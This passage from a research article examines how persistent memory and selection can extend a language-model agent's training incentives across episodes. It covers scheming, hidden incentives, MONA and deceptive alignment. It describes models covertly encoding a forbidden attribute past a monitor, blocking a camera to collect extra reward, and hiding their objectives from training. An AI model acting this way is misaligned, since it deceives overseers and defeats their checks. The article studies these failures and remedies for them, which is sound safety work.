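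Transfer to a different environment was less reliable. Shalev and colleagues trained reflectors in MiniHack and tested them on six types of chore in ALFWorld. The reflector given five attempts at a time beat the untrained model on four types and did worse on two. The one given three did worse than the untrained model on all six, and the actor's success on cleaning tasks fell from 56.7 to 39.6 percent. They suspect that small batches give too little reward to learn from, because training has no signal when every proposed set of instructions fails on every task.

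## When does persistent memory create a training incentive beyond one episode?

Many language-model agents keep notes from one session to the next. These notes can help an agent prepare for later sessions, but whether training rewards that preparation depends on which later consequences count when the developer trains the agent or chooses between versions of it.

The question matters for safety because some precautions assume that training rewards nothing beyond the current episode. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs* that a model that seeks reward only in the current episode has little reason to plant a flaw in a company's code that would help an AI system escape human control months later. It also has no reason to hide its abilities in a test whose results humans can check, since hiding them lowers its reward now. A model with longer-term aims might do both. Carlsmith calls a model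 a "schemer" if it seeks reward in training as a way to gain power later.

This protection weakens as episodes get longer, and it holds only if the episode ends where the developer thinks it does. For example, developers who edit the rewards of finished episodes may give a model an incentive to prevent such edits, which unintentionally extends the episode.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes between the *intuitive episode* and the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is a stretch of activity that a developer naturally treats as a unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. It can't be longer than the training run, because no update can depend on what happens after training ends.

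The episode a developer defines often matches the period over which training creates incentives, but it doesn't have to. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet training also rewards computations at one position that help predict later tokens. A developer who treated each prediction as a separate episode would therefore underestimate how far ahead the incentive extends.

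In RL², the intuitive episode is one run through the maze, but Duan and colleagues deliberately train on the reward from the whole trial, so the incentivized episode is the trial.

Carlsmith warns that the incentivized episode is hard to measure and recommends both studying the training process closely and running experiments. The three conditions from the second section (carry-over, credit and relevance) provide a structure for studying the training process.

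### Five arrangements

The table shows how the conditions apply to five ways of combining memory and training, assuming that the notes or other memory contain something useful for later episodes.

| Arrangement | Carry-over | Credit | Relevance | Incentive to act for later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights plus notes | yes | no | yes | none |
| Training on episode return, with notes from earlier sessions | yes | no | yes | none, if the cut-off holds |
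| Training on trial return | yes | yes | yes | yes, until the trial ends |
| Deployment beyond the trained trial | yes | no | yes | none for the extra episodes |
| Selection among systems by long-run results | yes | yes, through selection | yes | yes, but usually weaker |

When the weights are fixed, as in Reflexion, no training update reinforces writing a helpful note, even if the agent does better by reading it. The agent may still plan ahead because it learned to do so from human text or in earlier training. But if the developer later selects the series of sessions that ended well and trains the model to imitate them, that training reinforces the early notes because the later sessions succeeded.

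If training continues but counts only the current session's reward, the agent learns to use its old notes but has no incentive to write better ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a search agent this way when they set its cross-episode discount to zero.

This arrangement might still reinforce good notes, because a network that writes them earns more reward in the next session. Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 for taking and 10 for giving; otherwise, it gets 1 for taking and 0 for giving. Carlsmith was told that ordinary policy gradients learn to take, but he remained unsure whether the unexpectedly high rewards on days after an agent gave might reinforce giving.

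The derivation in the second section answers this for ordinary policy gradients. Yesterday's gift adds 10 to today's reward whichever action the agent chooses, so it cancels out on average, and taking stays ahead by 1. In the same way, a helpful old note doesn't by itself reinforce the writing of new ones. (The cut-off must hold in the value estimate too, since credit can also cross a reset that way.)

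Training on trial return meets all three conditions, but only up to the end of the trial. The span of the incentive can also differ between parts of the same system. In LaMer, Jiang and colleagues credit an action with rewards from up to two later attempts but a reflection only with rewards from the next attempt, so the agent's actions can have a longer incentivized episode than its reflections.

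Training never credited such an agent's actions with reward from episodes beyond the number in its training trials. If users run it for more episodes than that, whether it keeps preparing for later ones depends on how its learned behaviour generalizes. If the developer also updates the model on its conversations with users, whether this creates a new incentive depends on how those updates assign credit.

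The remaining arrangement, selection among trained agents, is the easiest to overlook. A developer might train ten versions of an agent on single sessions, let each work for a month with its memory intact, and release the one with the best results. No gradient crosses a reset, but a version that happened to write useful notes is more likely to be chosen.

In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and a developer then keeps the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to improve its last one would have an advantage. He expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent, at least in some set-ups. A rough calculation supports this, since choosing one agent out of 1,000 amounts to halving the pool about ten times, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight at each of many updates. The effects of selection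 can, however, add up if it is repeated.

### Hidden incentives in a repeated game

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can undo a developer's attempt to train only for immediate results. They separate three things that are easy to confuse:

- An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain. Otherwise, it is *hidden*.
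- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the problem is too hard. The researchers therefore made their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive the training method reveals.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the next step's first number easy to guess. A learner passes if it keeps guessing zero anyway.

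The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should learn to defect. (With a discount factor above 0.5, cooperating would be better.)

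The agent has no memory and can't observe its previous action. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Only the environment carries the effect of an action forward, as when a robot leaves a cupboard open.

With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. At each comparison, copies of the best 20 percent replace the worst 20 percent, and the program randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations with frequent comparisons, many learners came to cooperate. In the prediction test, large populations also often learned to make the guess that is rewarded only later.

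Selection among learners can create an incentive beyond one episode because it can act over a longer period than the training inside it. If population-based training compares learners after ten steps, a learner that cooperated at the ninth step has a higher reward at the tenth. Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step.

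Population-based training led to cooperation even with intervals of one step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. The paper gives an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once, and the program copies it over another agent, which then also earns 0.5 once. After that, both agents earn −0.5 because they defected at the previous step. By the paper's payoff table, the cooperators are now ahead, and selection starts to replace the defectors.

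*Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the test without any selection among learners. In this experiment, it estimated this value by averaging the rewards that followed the action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent usually repeats its last action, so cooperating mostly earns 0 and defecting −0.5, which can make the two averages about equal.

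In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating most of the time, and both averages stayed around −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. However, the agent kept cooperating only when it started with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and the first step counted as following a cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

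These results show that a discount factor of zero doesn't always keep the incentive hidden. They don't establish how strong the effect would be in a language model, because selecting among policies with one parameter is far easier than selecting among networks with billions of parameters.

### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor, so cooperation no longer gives the cooperator an advantage in selection.

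In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very short intervals between comparisons. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time, possibly because repeated copying makes the learners in a small population alike, so the next learner often has the same policy as the last. In the Q-learning experiment, no run settled on cooperation when swapping was used.

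Swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a system recommends news articles to ten types of user. Recommending an article to one type of user makes that type more interested in similar articles. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. The system learns to predict which article a user will click. It can raise its accuracy by modelling the users better or by changing them to make them easier to predict.

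The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each and compared learners every ten steps. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed interests more overall. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when accuracy was below that. It seems that only fairly capable learners could take advantage of the incentive.

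When the researchers added context swapping to population-based training, the users changed about as much as before. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made it harder for the system to learn. The copies of the simulation started with the same users but soon diverged, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in another. This divergence explains the poorer learning better than it explains why the users kept changing. Any recommendation in this simulation changes users to some extent, so removing the incentive to change them can't prevent all change.

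### What the remedies cost

Each remedy breaks at least one of the three conditions and takes away a different ability.

| Remedy | Condition it breaks | What the agent loses | How an incentive can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory at each reset | carry-over through memory | everything it learned in earlier episodes | the environment keeps traces of its actions |
| Cut returns at the reset | credit | the incentive to explore or write notes for later episodes | value estimates or selection bring the credit back |
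| Change the task at each reset | relevance | the benefit of remembering a particular task | some information is useful in every task |
| Swap contexts between learners | carry-over to the same learner | continuity with one user or environment | the next learner is a copy |

The eleven-arm bandit of Wang's group shows how much reward an agent can lose if each pull counts as an episode. Over five pulls, the best policy for trial return earns 20.55 on average because it pulls the informative arm first. If returns are cut off after every pull, the best policy skips that arm but can still remember the target once it finds it, and it earns 11 on average. If the designer clears the memory instead, the agent can do no better than choose an ordinary arm each time, for an average total of 7. Changing the target after every pull also limits the average total to 7.

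Cutting returns at episode boundaries is therefore the least disruptive of these remedies when the agent needs its memory. But it works only if the developer gets every part of the training code right, and later selecting systems by their long-run results can undo it. Developers can avoid the second problem by comparing candidate systems on single episodes that all start from the same fixed memory.

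Changing tasks between episodes does not reliably remove the incentive to influence later episodes, because some notes, such as one about how the overseer grades answers, could be useful in every task. If training credits earlier actions for later rewards, it can still reward the agent for gathering such information.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on what shorter optimization prevents. The paper is about *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up the unwanted reward of a later one.

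MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, with which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r_{\text{immediate}}(s,a)+r_{\text{approval}}(s,a).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards that actually follow. With MONA, an agent can still learn to take a useful first step only if the overseer predicts that the step will help. Farquhar and colleagues use a formal model of incentives to prove that the agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval score.

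MONA was tested in three environments. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, a language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to covertly encode nationality in its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. It scored higher than should be possible without that information, yet a monitor that penalized mentions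 of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing the stated nationality did not affect the model's accuracy.

The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The agent can block the camera with one of the boxes, then push in both and collect two rewards. Heath (2026) analysed the released data from the original neural-network experiments in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

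These figures confirm the published result but don't come from new full-scale training runs. Heath also trained agents with an approval score from a learned model. The best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low rate may reflect too little training.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model again learned to pass on the nationality, this time through the tone of the summary.

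LaMer's reward for a reflection depends on the next attempt's success, so training could reinforce information hidden in the reflection that a human reader wouldn't notice. A developer could instead have an overseer grade each note by how useful it looks, without seeing the next session. The agent would then have an incentive to write notes that seem useful to the overseer. None of these studies tried this with memory that persists between sessions. The two language-model experiments have only two steps, both within one episode, so they only indirectly support cutting returns between sessions.

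Longer optimization horizons made cheating more common in Camera Dropbox but also tended to improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA would probably miss good strategies that surprise the overseer, such as the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's Go games, which experts at first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that returns the answers the tests expect.

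Short-sighted optimization removes the incentive to exploit later rewards, but it doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted system. Carlsmith points out that training on good predictions of long-term results can produce a system that pursues those results, even though each update depends only on the short term. For example, if an overseer rewards actions that will probably increase a company's profits over ten years, the best policy may be to aim for those profits.

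### An incentive is not yet a goal

Even if training rewards an agent for preparing later episodes, the trained agent may not aim to do well in them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the *base objective*, the criterion training uses to select a network, and the *mesa-objective*, the criterion, if any, the network uses to choose its actions. A network has a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible actions or plans and evaluates them. Otherwise, it follows rules of thumb that worked in training.

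Training on whole trials could plausibly produce agents whose objectives extend to later episodes. Hubinger and colleagues expect networks to learn internal search when tasks vary so much that no fixed set of rules would work in all of them, and RL² trains on many different tasks. They also cite RL² as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They suggest that a long-term objective is most likely to arise if good performance requires planning between episodes, which trial return can reward.

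Carlsmith adds that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that learns to solve mathematical problems in five minutes may still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, but some people plan for the next trillion.

The opposing view is that training only makes rewarded actions more likely and may produce nothing more than useful habits. Carlsmith cites Turner and Ringer, who argue that an agent trained on reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. In the eleven-arm bandit, a network could follow the rule "pull the informative arm, then the arm it points to" without representing later rewards. The network that Wang's group trained on the two-step task appeared to plan, but it could have behaved the same way by remembering which state was good.

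Hubinger and colleagues expect many networks to rely on rules of thumb, especially if developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. They also note that "optimizer" has no precise general definition, which makes it hard to tell from a network's behaviour alone whether it is one. It seems safer to assume that the small RL² agents rely on rules of thumb, because their tasks can be solved without any search. That assumption is less safe for a language model that writes out plans and compares them before acting.

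Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, a major concern in AI safety, in which a model behaves well in training so that later updates won't change its objective. This requires an objective that extends across weight updates. In RL², however, the weights stay fixed throughout a trial, and the program clears the memory before the next one. An agent can therefore plan across several episodes without caring about anything after the next update. Trial return rewards this planning, but it doesn't reward the agent for protecting its objective from training.

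Memory that survives weight updates would remove part of this separation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model with such memory could build on its earlier reasoning, and might work out what its training rewards before training has corrected its objective. This could happen even if the developer cuts off returns at every reset, because the model only needs to read its old notes.

A habit can also cause harm without any goal behind it. If training has rewarded an agent for leaving itself access to useful files, the agent may do so in a session where nobody wants it to. Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent has no such goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue multi-step reward hacks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere, citing Ngo's 2020 argument against short-sighted training.

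Training somewhat discourages goals that extend beyond the trial. In the last episode of a trial, trying the unknown option from the two-option example reduces reward by 0.1 on average and brings no later gain. An agent that wants reward in all future episodes would try it anyway and lose reward, provided it knows that the trial is about to end but expects to keep its memory. Carlsmith suggests creating such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering a model fewer gold coins now in return for more after the episode, and training it not to accept. But a model that understands how its training works could turn the offer down for strategic reasons, so he expects the method to work best before a model has that understanding.
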